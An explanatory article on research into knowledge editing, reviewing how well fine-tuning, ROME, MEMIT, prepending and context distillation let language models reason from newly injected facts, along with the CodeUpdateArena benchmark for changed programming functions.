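# Greg Durrett's group on knowledge editing and propagating updates to language models

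## The problem: models that can repeat a new fact but not reason from it

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's weights to add or correct a piece of knowledge. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned about the world. They contain nothing about films released or wildfires named after training ends. Editing aims to fill such gaps without repeating the whole of training.

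Suppose a model has never encountered the television series *Dracula*, and an engineer wants to give it one sentence describing *Dracula* as a horror drama serial developed by Mark Gatiss. The engineer can add the sentence to the prompt, the text the model receives when it is used. This is called prepending, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The engineer can also change the weights, most simply by fine-tuning, which here means training the existing model further on the sentence. Either method can be tested with an inference that people make without noticing, from "horror" to "scared": given "Dracula makes me feel", the model should rate "scared" as a more likely next word than "athletic" or "brave".

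The incomplete sentence is a probe sentence. Researchers call the step propagation, meaning that the edited model uses an injected fact to draw conclusions that the injected text does not state. Efficacy measures how well the edited model does on questions that need the new knowledge. Specificity measures how far the edit leaves the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs unchanged. An edit is not useful if it makes the model describe every series as frightening.

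Where a probe has a list of possible answers, researchers count how often the right one gets the highest probability. Where it has none, they use perplexity. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of the right answer, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

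Greg Durrett and Eunsol Choi studied propagation between 2022 and 2025 with their students Yasumasa Onoe, Michael Zhang, Shankar Padmanabhan and Zeyu Leo Liu. The work began at the University of Texas at Austin, where Durrett was a professor until 2025. His group, the TAUR Lab, is now at New York University.

### Ways to write a fact into the weights

Fine-tuning a model on a definition works like its original training. The model predicts the definition token by token, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the definition more probable. This procedure does not train the model to predict the definition's consequences.

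ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is more surgical. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object: the Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle. They scrambled the subject's name inside the network, restored one internal state at a time, and saw which restorations brought the right answer back. Feed-forward modules in the middle layers turned out to matter most, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats one such module as a memory that pairs keys (subjects) with values (what the model recalls about them), and replaces its weight matrix $W$ with

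$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Here $k_*$ is the subject's key, and $C$ is a summary of the other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the value that would yield the new object and the value that the old weights return. The new matrix returns $v_*$ for this subject and changes the values it returns for other keys as little as possible.

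ROME writes one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and edits thousands of facts at once. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, a model with six billion parameters gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one at a time. With MEMIT, the model still gave the new answer 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. This is a demanding test of storage, but it doesn't test inference, because the model can answer a reworded question by recalling the edited fact.

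MEND, the last of the methods, trains a second network to turn the fine-tuning signal for a fact into a better-behaved weight change.

### What a definition teaches

To test inference, the group first needed entities that a model could not have read about. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected entities such as storms, films, vaccines and companies with a starting date between 2017 and 2021 in the Wikidata database. They left out people because a birth date is a poor indicator of when someone became known. The first sentence of each entity's Wikipedia article serves as its definition, and later sentences with a few words masked serve as probes. To check that the masked words depend on the entity, they replaced its name with "the entity", and the median perplexity rose by 32.2%.

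In that first paper, the model's weights stayed fixed, and the only help it received was a definition of the entity prepended to the input. This helped most when the model had the least information about the entity. For T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, the definition cut perplexity from 19.43 to 13.60 on entities from 2020 and 2021, but only from 13.02 to 11.04 on popular ones.

A year later, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, asked whether changing the model's weights could do the same. They injected an entity's one-sentence definition into the model and compared the model before and after on a probe sentence about that entity. Fine-tuning started from the original model for each example, so edits did not accumulate.

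They used 1,000 probes about 208 entities from Entity Cloze by Date, all dated January 2020 or later. The probes are hard even for people. In one about the likely effects of "Brexit and the end of" something, the missing words are "free movement", which nobody could infer from a definition that gives the date of Britain's withdrawal. Only 29 of the 1,000 answers appear in the definitions.

For a fairer test, the group wrote a second dataset by hand, Entity Inferences, with 170 probes about 85 entities (television series, natural disasters and invented people). Each probe has about ten candidate answers. Some probes test what the definition states, such as a series's genre, and others require common sense, as the *Dracula* example does. The answer appears in the definition for 92 of the 170 probes.

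Finally, they filtered Entity Cloze by Date to an easy subset of 152 probes whose answers all appear word for word in the definition. In a typical case, the definition describes a fire burning in a forest in Arizona, and the correct answer is "Arizona".

The results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Method | Entity Inferences, accuracy (%) | Entity Inferences, specificity (%) | Entity Cloze by Date, perplexity | Easy subset, perplexity |
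|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.1 | 34.1 | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 57.7 | 18.3 | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 48.8 | 16.4 | 38.7 | 19.6 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 34.4 | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Prepending the definition | 60.0 | 34.1 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Prepending another entity's definition | 27.7 | 34.1 | 55.1 | 35.7 |

On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning scores almost as high as prepending, but it lowers specificity, which is accuracy on probes about other, similar entities, from 34.1 to 18.3. After learning about one series, the model correctly answered just over half as many questions about other series as before.

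On Entity Cloze by Date, both the damage and most of the benefit disappear. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 38.8 to 36.8, while putting the same sentence in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. MEND made it worse. Both methods did cut perplexity by about 40% on the easy subset, where the answer was a string the model had just trained on, so the model had clearly learned the edited text.

ROME needs facts as triples, but definitions are not written that way. On Entity Inferences with GPT2-XL, ROME raised accuracy from 32.9 to 54.3, while specificity fell modestly from 32.9 to 29.9. Fine-tuning raised accuracy further, to 62.9, but lowered specificity to 24.1. On Entity Cloze by Date, ROME produced perplexities above 100, which Onoe and colleagues left out of their main results because they considered them unfair to the method. The exclusion is understandable, since their conversion of a sentence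 about the 2020 UEFA Super Cup has "UEFA" as its subject and "was the" as its object, which loses whatever the sentence said about football.

### Where the failure comes from

A poor score after an edit could mean that the definition holds nothing useful for the probe. The prepending row speaks against this, and the row below it rules out the idea that any extra text would do: another entity's definition made GPT-Neo much worse. (T5 is less clear-cut. A random definition helped it a little on Entity Cloze by Date.)

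It could also mean that a few steps of fine-tuning cannot change the model enough without damaging it. To check, Onoe and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the probe sentence itself, answer included, and then tested it on the same probe. This gives an informal upper bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. On the easy subset, ordinary fine-tuning and MEND came reasonably close to the bound. On Entity Cloze by Date they fell far short, and longer training on the definition raised perplexity on the probes.

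The main experiments trained less on Entity Cloze by Date than on Entity Inferences, with half as many passes and a learning rate some 170 times lower. This difference probably explains much of the contrast in specificity. It does not seem to explain the weak propagation, because more training still did not help in the train-on-test experiment, which used a learning rate ten times higher than the main one for up to eight passes.

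The other analysis sorts the probes by their word overlap with the definition. Fine-tuning helped on average when the definition contained the answer, but when it did not, most changes on Entity Cloze by Date were close to zero. Onoe and colleagues then measured a looser form of overlap, the share of words a probe and its definition have in common. Probes with more overlap tended to improve more on Entity Inferences, but they found almost no relation on Entity Cloze by Date.

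Prepending the definition also helps most when the answer can be copied from it, so copying explains some of prepending's lead, but not much. If the 29 probes with a copyable answer were of average difficulty, predicting all of them perfectly would lower the average perplexity from 38.8 to about 35, while prepending lowered it to 22.5. The definition therefore contains information about the other probes too. GPT-Neo can use that information when the definition is in the prompt, but training on the definition mostly teaches the model to reproduce it.

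Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that their test is narrow. It uses small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and only English text. They limited it to new entities because a change to an existing one can affect too many other facts to track. If an organisation changes its name, for example, facts about everything connected with it may need to change. The entities were also not all strictly new. Brexit is dated January 2020, but newspapers had used the word for years, and GPT-Neo's training data included Wikipedia as of March 2020. This does not favour prepending over fine-tuning, since both started from the same model.

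### The case for and against prepending

Prepending a new entity's definition to the prompt works well, but Onoe and colleagues reject it as a solution because a longer prompt requires more computation at every use, and the amount grows with the number of new entities. Prepending also leaves the model itself out of date. They use the method to show how much a model could learn from a definition.

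Retrieval reduces the computation needed to supply new facts in the prompt, because a search program looks through a store of facts and adds only the relevant ones. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares retrieval with several editors on RippleEdits, a set of questions about an edit's consequences. Retrieval came first on both models tested. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.438, compared with 0.145 for ROME, but still left more than half of the questions unsolved.

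Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a stark version of the 2023 result in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. They used questions that each need about four facts, identified which of those facts a model lacked, and supplied the missing ones either in the prompt or by fine-tuning. An answer counted only if it was right and the reasoning agreed with every required fact. On questions from Wikidata, Qwen-3 1.7B's score rose from 4.5% to 83.6% with the missing facts in its prompt, but only to 4.8% with fine-tuning.

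But the largest Llama-3.2 model in the test, with the same help in its prompt, improved only from 12.5% to 13.1%, and no model gained more than a few points on programming problems. The Qwen model also dropped from 83.6% to 22.2% when the prompt held the missing facts for 500 questions at once. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored between 69.8% and 71.4% however many facts the prompt held. The worry about scale is therefore well founded for some small models, but not for prompting in general.

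### Later tests of the same failure

Were the 2023 models simply too small to reason? Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, went up to 33 billion parameters, with about 5,000 questions that call for comparing, sorting, counting or arithmetic. They might swap the records of two ice hockey teams, for instance, and then ask which team has won more championships. The score is the share of answers that move from the old one to the new one. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the results were:

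| Model size | Facts in the prompt (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.3 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| 13 billion | 44.7 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 33 billion | 54.8 | 12.5 | not run |

Size helps a great deal when the facts are in the prompt. After fine-tuning it does not help at all.

Hua and colleagues also split the task into two factors. With $P'$ for probability under the edited model and $Q$ for the question,

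$$P'(\text{new answer} \mid Q) = P'(\text{new facts} \mid Q)\cdot P'(\text{new answer} \mid Q, \text{new facts}).$$

The model has to recall the new facts and then reason coherently from them. Fine-tuning mostly preserved coherent reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 81.4% of the written reasoning still supported its conclusion, compared with 87.4% before the edit. But the fine-tuned models had trouble with recall. Their written reasoning seldom agreed with the new facts, even though they assigned those facts a higher probability than the old ones. With MEMIT, the share of reasoning that supported its conclusion fell to 15.1%. Many of the facts in this test fit badly into the triples that MEMIT requires, so this figure may make the other methods look better by comparison.

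Closer tests have also found problems with specificity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked more than 430,000 facts into a graph, fine-tuned models on false replacements (the capital of France becomes Lyon), and checked facts up to five links away that the models had previously answered correctly. The models now got over a third of them wrong. "Propagation" in the title refers to this unintended damage, not to the inferences that Onoe and colleagues wanted. Facts were most likely to turn wrong when many other facts shared their answers. Training the model to keep its old behaviour on a small set of such popular facts reduced the errors in one model from 79.8% to 68.0%. The 2023 paper had found almost no harm on Entity Cloze by Date, but it checked 40 popular entities with no particular connection to the edit, which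 can miss damage to closely linked facts.

The most direct evidence on why models can recall new facts but not reason from them comes from *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026). Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models had not known. For example, a model learned which gene is active in the embryo and which drug targets that gene, and was then asked a question that required both facts. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the single facts but correctly answered 5% to 18% of the questions that combined them.

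Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal representation of the question's starting entity from one layer into another, adding no new information. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying in the representation of an unrelated fact reached only 19%. They conclude that fine-tuning stores the fact in early or late layers, while the model chains facts together in the middle ones. Finding the best layers requires knowing the answers, so this method can diagnose the failure but not fix it. However, adding a training term that pulls the middle-layer representation towards the late one nearly doubled accuracy on joined questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models. Letting the model write out its steps also improved accuracy considerably, up to 39% in Qwen2.5-7B, so part of the failure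 comes from answering in one go.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) finds a similar fault. Models correctly answered about 30% of the two-step questions that depended on a fact learned through fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5, the representation of the middle link in the chain stayed as far from the new entity as before the edit. The paper's editing method, LEGIBLE, moves that representation closer, and the edited models then did better on these questions than the unedited models did with their original facts.

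## Distillation: teaching the model to predict as if it had read the definition

Context distillation trains a model to make the same predictions without a definition in its prompt as it makes with the definition prepended. It aims to give the model the benefit of the definition without the longer prompt.

The technique began as a solution to a different problem. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations to make a language model behave like a polite, helpful assistant. They wanted the same behaviour without the prompt taking up part of the model's limited input every time. Fine-tuning a model on a text teaches it that such texts are common, rather than that it has just read one. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt continues with 64, but a model fine-tuned on that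 list does not start with 64.

They therefore trained the model with the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $X$ is ordinary text, half of it from the original training data and half from the question site Stack Exchange. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a "teacher" gives each possible token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and a "student" gives it $Q(v)$, then

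$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

On many tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, though people who compared the two models' answers preferred the prompted model's about 53% of the time.

### The algorithm

In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, including Durrett and Choi, replace the assistant prompt with an entity's definition. Their example is ChatGPT, which is unknown to any model whose training data ends before November 2022. The method has four steps.

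1. A generator model reads the definition of ChatGPT and writes five continuations of up to 40 tokens. These are the transfer set. The generator can be the model itself or a stronger one, and each continuation must contain the name "ChatGPT".
2. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads the definition followed by a continuation. At each position it gives a probability distribution over the next token.
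3. The student, which is the model to be edited, reads the continuation alone and does the same.
4. An optimiser changes the student's weights to bring its distributions closer to the teacher's. GPT-Neo went through each continuation five times, which makes 25 updates per entity.

For a definition $d$ and a continuation $c$ in which the name ends at position $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|c|-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_t(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j})\,\|\,M_s(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\big),$$

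with $M_t$ for the teacher and $M_s$ for the student.

The sum starts after the name to preserve specificity. In a continuation that begins "Many people now use ChatGPT", the student's context doesn't show what the sentence is about until the name appears, while the teacher's context already includes a description of a chatbot. Training on the tokens before the name would push the model to predict words about chatbots in all kinds of sentences.

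After the name, the student has something to attach the knowledge to. As an illustration with invented numbers, let only three tokens be possible after "ChatGPT can": "respond", "be" and "fly". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.66 + 0 - 0.16 = 0.50$$

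nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The update makes "respond" more likely and "fly" less likely. Had the two distributions been equal, the divergence would have been zero and the weights would have stayed as they were.

The model learns only where the definition changes its predictions. Padmanabhan and colleagues looked at which tokens in the continuations became more probable once GPT-Neo had read the definition. The tokens that gained most were those copied from the definition and some that a reader could infer from it, such as "Dhaka" when the definition mentions Bangladesh. The probability of unrelated words such as "asset" hardly changed.

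Fine-tuning on the continuations lacks this filter, because it makes every token in them more likely, including the invented ones. GPT-Neo's own continuations for NewJeans, a South Korean girl group, give the group's debut as November 2007 in one sentence and October 2012 in another. The definition contains no dates, so it should do little to raise the probability the teacher assigns to either.

### How much of the gap it closes

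The main test used 1,000 probe sentences from Entity Cloze by Date about 153 entities from 2022. These entities are too recent to have appeared in the training data of GPT-3.5, the stronger of the generators. The table also gives results on the handwritten Entity Inferences probes.

| Method | Entity Cloze by Date, GPT-Neo (perplexity) | Entity Cloze by Date, LLaMA-2-7B (perplexity) | Entity Inferences, GPT-Neo (accuracy, %) | Entity Inferences, GPT-Neo (specificity, %) |
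|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0 | 8.6 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 | 57.7 | 18.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and transfer set | 28.9 | 8.9 | 66.5 | 28.8 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 26.0 | 8.0 | 61.8 | 32.6 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5 continuations | 25.3 | 7.8 | 65.9 | 32.5 |
| Prepending the definition | 21.9 | 7.2 | 60.0 | 34.1 |

On Entity Cloze by Date, prepending the definition lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity by 9.1, distillation by 5.7 and fine-tuning by 2.5. Distillation achieved about 63% of the reduction from prepending, and fine-tuning about 27%. For LLaMA-2-7B, prepending lowered perplexity by 1.4 and distillation by 0.8, or 57% as much, while fine-tuning raised it slightly. Perplexities are not comparable between the two models because the models tokenize text differently. Some of the entities may also have appeared in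 LLaMA-2's training data, which would leave it less to learn from the definitions.

The Entity Inferences results are more mixed. On GPT-Neo, fine-tuning on the transfer set was slightly more accurate than distillation (66.5 to 65.9), but it lowered specificity by 5.3 points, compared with 1.6 for distillation. On GPT2-XL, distillation was more accurate (65.3 to 59.4) but lowered specificity by 4.2 points, while fine-tuning on the transfer set did not lower it. When GPT2-XL generated its own continuations, distillation scored 58.2, below the 62.9 of plain fine-tuning on the definition.

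Distillation can beat prepending on this dataset, which is surprising because the teacher is the model with the definition prepended. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's continuations included information missing from the definition. This is possible because many of these entities date from 2020 and 2021, and GPT-3.5's training data ran to June 2021. That could not happen on the 2022 probes, where the choice of generator mattered much less. GPT-Neo reached 26.0 with its own clumsy continuations and 25.3 with GPT-3.5's fluent ones, so the method does not depend on a stronger model.

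### Knowledge or Wikipedia style?

The probes and definitions both come from Wikipedia, so a model could lower its perplexity by adapting to encyclopedic prose without learning anything about the entity. Padmanabhan and colleagues checked for this on GPT-Neo by giving the teacher the wrong definition or distilling on the wrong sentences.

| Definition | Transfer set | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
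| Another entity's | Correct | +2.6 |
| Correct | Other entities' | −2.1 |
| Correct | Other entities', with the right name added in front | −4.3 |
| Correct | Correct | −5.7 |

Using another entity's definition made the model worse, whereas it should have worked nearly as well as the right one if style explained the improvement. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that sentences written about other entities, with the right name added to the front, still gave three quarters of the full improvement. The knowledge must therefore come mainly from the definition, through the teacher's probabilities, and the sentences serve as places to compare the two models.

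Style may explain a small part of the 5.7-point drop in perplexity, because GPT-Neo's perplexity on unrelated Wikipedia sentences also fell by half a point after distillation, from 26.1 to 25.6.

Variety in the transfer set helps somewhat. Ten updates on the same continuation brought perplexity to 25.3, while ten updates on different continuations brought it to 23.5. Distillation also made the definition more predictable, though the student never trained on it. With more updates, distillation kept improving predictions on both the definition and the probes, while fine-tuning kept improving only predictions on the definition.

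### Many entities at once, and false facts

To inject several entities together, Padmanabhan and colleagues combined the entities' transfer sets and shuffled them. The method still worked with 150 entities, the most they tried, while MEMIT began to raise perplexity with more than 25 entities. Specificity stayed about the same on GPT2-XL but fell slightly on GPT-Neo. The experiment did not test the thousands of entities that a real update might involve.

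The method did less well at overwriting facts. CounterFact, a benchmark introduced with ROME, contains false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Its efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. A second score measures the same thing on paraphrased prompts, and a third measures specificity by checking that facts about related subjects are unchanged, such as the Louvre being in Paris. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low value on any of them lowers it sharply.

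On 150 of these edits to GPT2-XL, distillation scored 42.2 overall, compared with 32.3 for ROME and 51.8 for constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight may move. Distillation did better than constrained fine-tuning on reworded questions (68.0% against 42.7%) but worse on efficacy (79.3% against 99.3%) and specificity (22.8% against 40.9%). Padmanabhan and colleagues think that blatantly false statements may disturb a model more than true statements about something new. That seems plausible, since a model has more associations to disturb for the Eiffel Tower than for a new name.

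### Instruction-tuned models and whole documents

The models in the 2023 experiments had at most seven billion parameters and were trained only to predict text. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not know whether the method would work on instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, solve problems and write code. Nearly everyone who uses a language model uses an instruction-tuned one, and an update that erased those skills would be useless.

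The first author took up the question at Cornell, without Durrett. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) first measured how much fine-tuning damages a model's other skills. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic news passages about changes in the world. Its score on questions about the news rose from 15.5 to 40.9, but its score for following instructions fell from 80.7 to 65.8 and its mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5. The skills that had gained most from post-training generally lost most, as though fine-tuning were undoing it.

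Their own method, DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), needs no generated text, because a document already contains continuations of itself. DiSC picks about five sentences from a document. The teacher predicts each one after reading everything before it, and the student predicts the same sentence with nothing before it. For a set $I$ of chosen sentences $s_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DiSC}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(s_i \mid s_1 \dots s_{i-1})\,\|\,P_S(s_i)\big).$$

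Suppose a passage opens with the news that a football club has moved to another city, and its fifth sentence describes the club's next home match. The teacher predicts the new city in that sentence, and the student has to store the move in its weights to match that prediction. Each model needs to process the document only once per update, and DiSC doesn't need a generated transfer set. Its loss covers the whole sentence, so it also drops the rule about tokens before the name.

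To compare methods fairly, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal varied the learning rate and chose, for each method, the version that learned most while losing no more than about five points in instruction-following, mathematics or coding. Scores on the news questions were:

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | 2023 distillation | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
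| Qwen-2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

The 2023 method works on instruction-tuned models, but unreliably. It beat fine-tuning in four of eight cases, counting a second dataset of biomedical articles. It mostly preserved general skills. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, scored 79.4 for following instructions and 49.2 in mathematics, almost the same as before. But Qwen3-8B dropped from 85.5 to 75.9 in following instructions, well past the five-point allowance.

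DiSC came first in all eight cases. But the news questions are multiple-choice and mainly check whether a model remembers an update and prefers it to the outdated fact. They are a weak test of propagation, which was the purpose of the 2023 method.

Other researchers now treat this kind of distillation as a standard method. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses a version of it to test how well language models write teaching material, with a student model trained only on text from before 1931.

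### Training on the student's own text

In the 2023 method and in DiSC, the student trains on text that it did not write. In use, a model continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike what it trained on. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the student on its own output, which researchers call "on-policy" training. The student writes an answer without the context. The teacher, which has the context, then gives its probabilities at every position in that answer, and the student moves towards them. Ye and colleagues also minimised reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, whereas the 2023 method used forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$.

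On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% unaided and 66.4% with a helpful system prompt (standing instructions placed before every question). Ordinary context distillation of that prompt raised the score to 71.0%, and the on-policy version raised it to 76.3%. However, the contexts in these experiments were instructions and general advice. A model can often arrive at good behaviour without being told how, which isn't true of a fact it has never read.

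For facts, by contrast, ordinary distillation works better than on-policy distillation. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) trained models on single research papers, then asked questions about those papers without providing the text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.39 after on-policy distillation with reverse KL and 0.44 after ordinary distillation with forward KL. With the paper in its prompt, it scored 0.76.

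This is partly because, under reverse KL, the push on a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.6 while the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL raises the student's score for that token with a strength of about 0.6, and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.007. New facts consist largely of tokens to which the student gives low probability. Writing its own text also holds the student back. If a code to be learned is ABCD and the student begins with X, the rest of its answer gives it no practice in continuing from A. Cho and colleagues got the best result, 0.56, by using forward KL and the teacher's tokens mainly where the two models disagree strongly.

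On-policy training may still help a model keep what it has learned. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. For example, the model learned about a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and had to infer whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen. After learning the last fact, the model correctly answered 13% of questions about the earlier facts when trained by ordinary distillation, and 27% to 31% when trained on-policy.

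Plain fine-tuning did better than either, scoring 46%, when each fact came with 24 varied examples that restated it, answered questions about it and drew out its consequences. When the training data only repeated the bare statement, fine-tuning scored 1%. The 46% result weakens the case for distillation, which in 2023 had done better than fine-tuning on the transfer set when tested on Entity Cloze by Date. The examples may explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5, a capable model, wrote the new ones to teach the fact, while the 2023 continuations were whatever a generator wrote next.

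The student's accuracy also depends on what the teacher reads. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports an on-policy experiment in which the student reached 89% accuracy on new knowledge when the teacher saw both an article and a worked answer, and 75% when the teacher saw only the article.

### When the context comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that a model that has absorbed a prompt through distillation often becomes less accurate when it reads the prompt again. Restoring the context after on-policy distillation lowered accuracy in eight of the 14 combinations of models and tasks they tried. Before distillation, a medical system prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. Afterwards, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and 15.7% of the answers it had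 right without the prompt became wrong when the prompt was restored.

This can happen because the loss trains the student only on inputs without the context, so its behaviour with the context can drift. Wang and colleagues added a term that pulls the student's predictions with the context towards its predictions without it. In the medical example, the share of spoiled answers fell to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3%. The added term can hurt performance where the context is still useful. In one navigation game, it cut the win rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1%.

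These contexts were again instructions and hints, and each result comes from a single training run. The same could happen with facts if a search program gave an edited model a definition already stored in its weights, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

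## CodeUpdateArena: can a model learn that a programming function has changed?

In the work described so far, edited models only had to supply a missing phrase or answer a question. Code is a stricter test because when a software library changes, a model has to call the changed function correctly inside a working program, not just recite the release notes.

A library is a collection of ready-made functions. Its API (application programming interface) specifies each function's name, the arguments it accepts and what it returns. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the function `numpy.argsort` returns the positions of a list's items in sorted order. For the list 30, 10, 20 it returns 1, 2, 0, because Python counts from zero and the smallest number is at position 1. Suppose NumPy's developers add a true-or-false option, `reverse`, so that `numpy.argsort(scores, reverse=True)` puts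 the largest number first and returns 0, 2, 1. A model that has learned about this change should be able to use the option when someone asks for a program that ranks athletes from best to worst.

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Durrett and Choi's group, uses invented changes to programming functions. Its running example is a made-up `reverse` option. Liu and colleagues invented the changes because any real one will probably end up in the training data of the next generation of models, and a correct program would then no longer show that an edit had worked.

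### Inventing 161 updates

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote most of the benchmark in four steps.

1. It received a function's name, its documentation and a type of change, such as "add an argument". It wrote a description of the update, the new way to call the function, new documentation and a reason why a library designer might want the change.
2. It wrote ten unit tests, which are short programs that check a function's output. For `argsort`, these might cover an empty list or the use of `reverse` together with an existing option.
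3. It wrote the new function, usually by wrapping the old one. Liu and colleagues kept the result if it passed at least 70% of the tests and more of them than the old function did. About 41% of the proposed updates got a working function this way.
4. For each update it wrote several programming problems, each with a real-world scenario, its own tests and a reference solution that uses the new function.

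Liu and colleagues then read the updates and removed about 53% of them as duplicates or trivial changes. They also removed near-identical problems, tests that the reference solution failed (the test was almost always at fault), and any update with fewer than three valid problems. This left 161 updates to 54 functions in seven Python packages, with 670 problems.

Most of the problems are sound. With the documentation in its prompt, GPT-4 solved 85.1% of them within five attempts. Liu and colleagues inspected 66 that it failed in an early version and found a wrong test in 13 and a faulty specification in two. It is less clear that the updates are realistic. One adds an `inverse` option to `math.pow`, Python's function for powers, so that it returns $1/x^y$, which few programmers would need an option for.

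### Counting only programs that use the update

A model can often solve a problem without the new feature. For example, `numpy.flip(numpy.argsort(scores))` ranks the athletes just as well by sorting the old way and flipping the result. UPass, the benchmark's main measure, excludes such workarounds by counting a program only if it passes all the tests with the new function installed and fails at least one with the old function. The version with `reverse=True` counts because it crashes with the old function, while the flipped version passes with both and is excluded.

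Liu and colleagues had to correct some of the tests before this worked. Those tests called the updated function to calculate the right answer, so they failed with the old function installed, regardless of what the program did. As a result, programs that worked around the updated function were counted as using it. After the researchers replaced these calls with fixed values, the score of one unedited model, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5, dropped from 20.0% to 3.2%.

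Models write a different program each time, so the score is a probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs is correct. If a model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of selections of $k$ programs that contain no correct one. With five programs, two of them correct, pass@1 is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$ and pass@2 is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. UPass@k uses the same formula but counts a program as correct only if it also depends on the update. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

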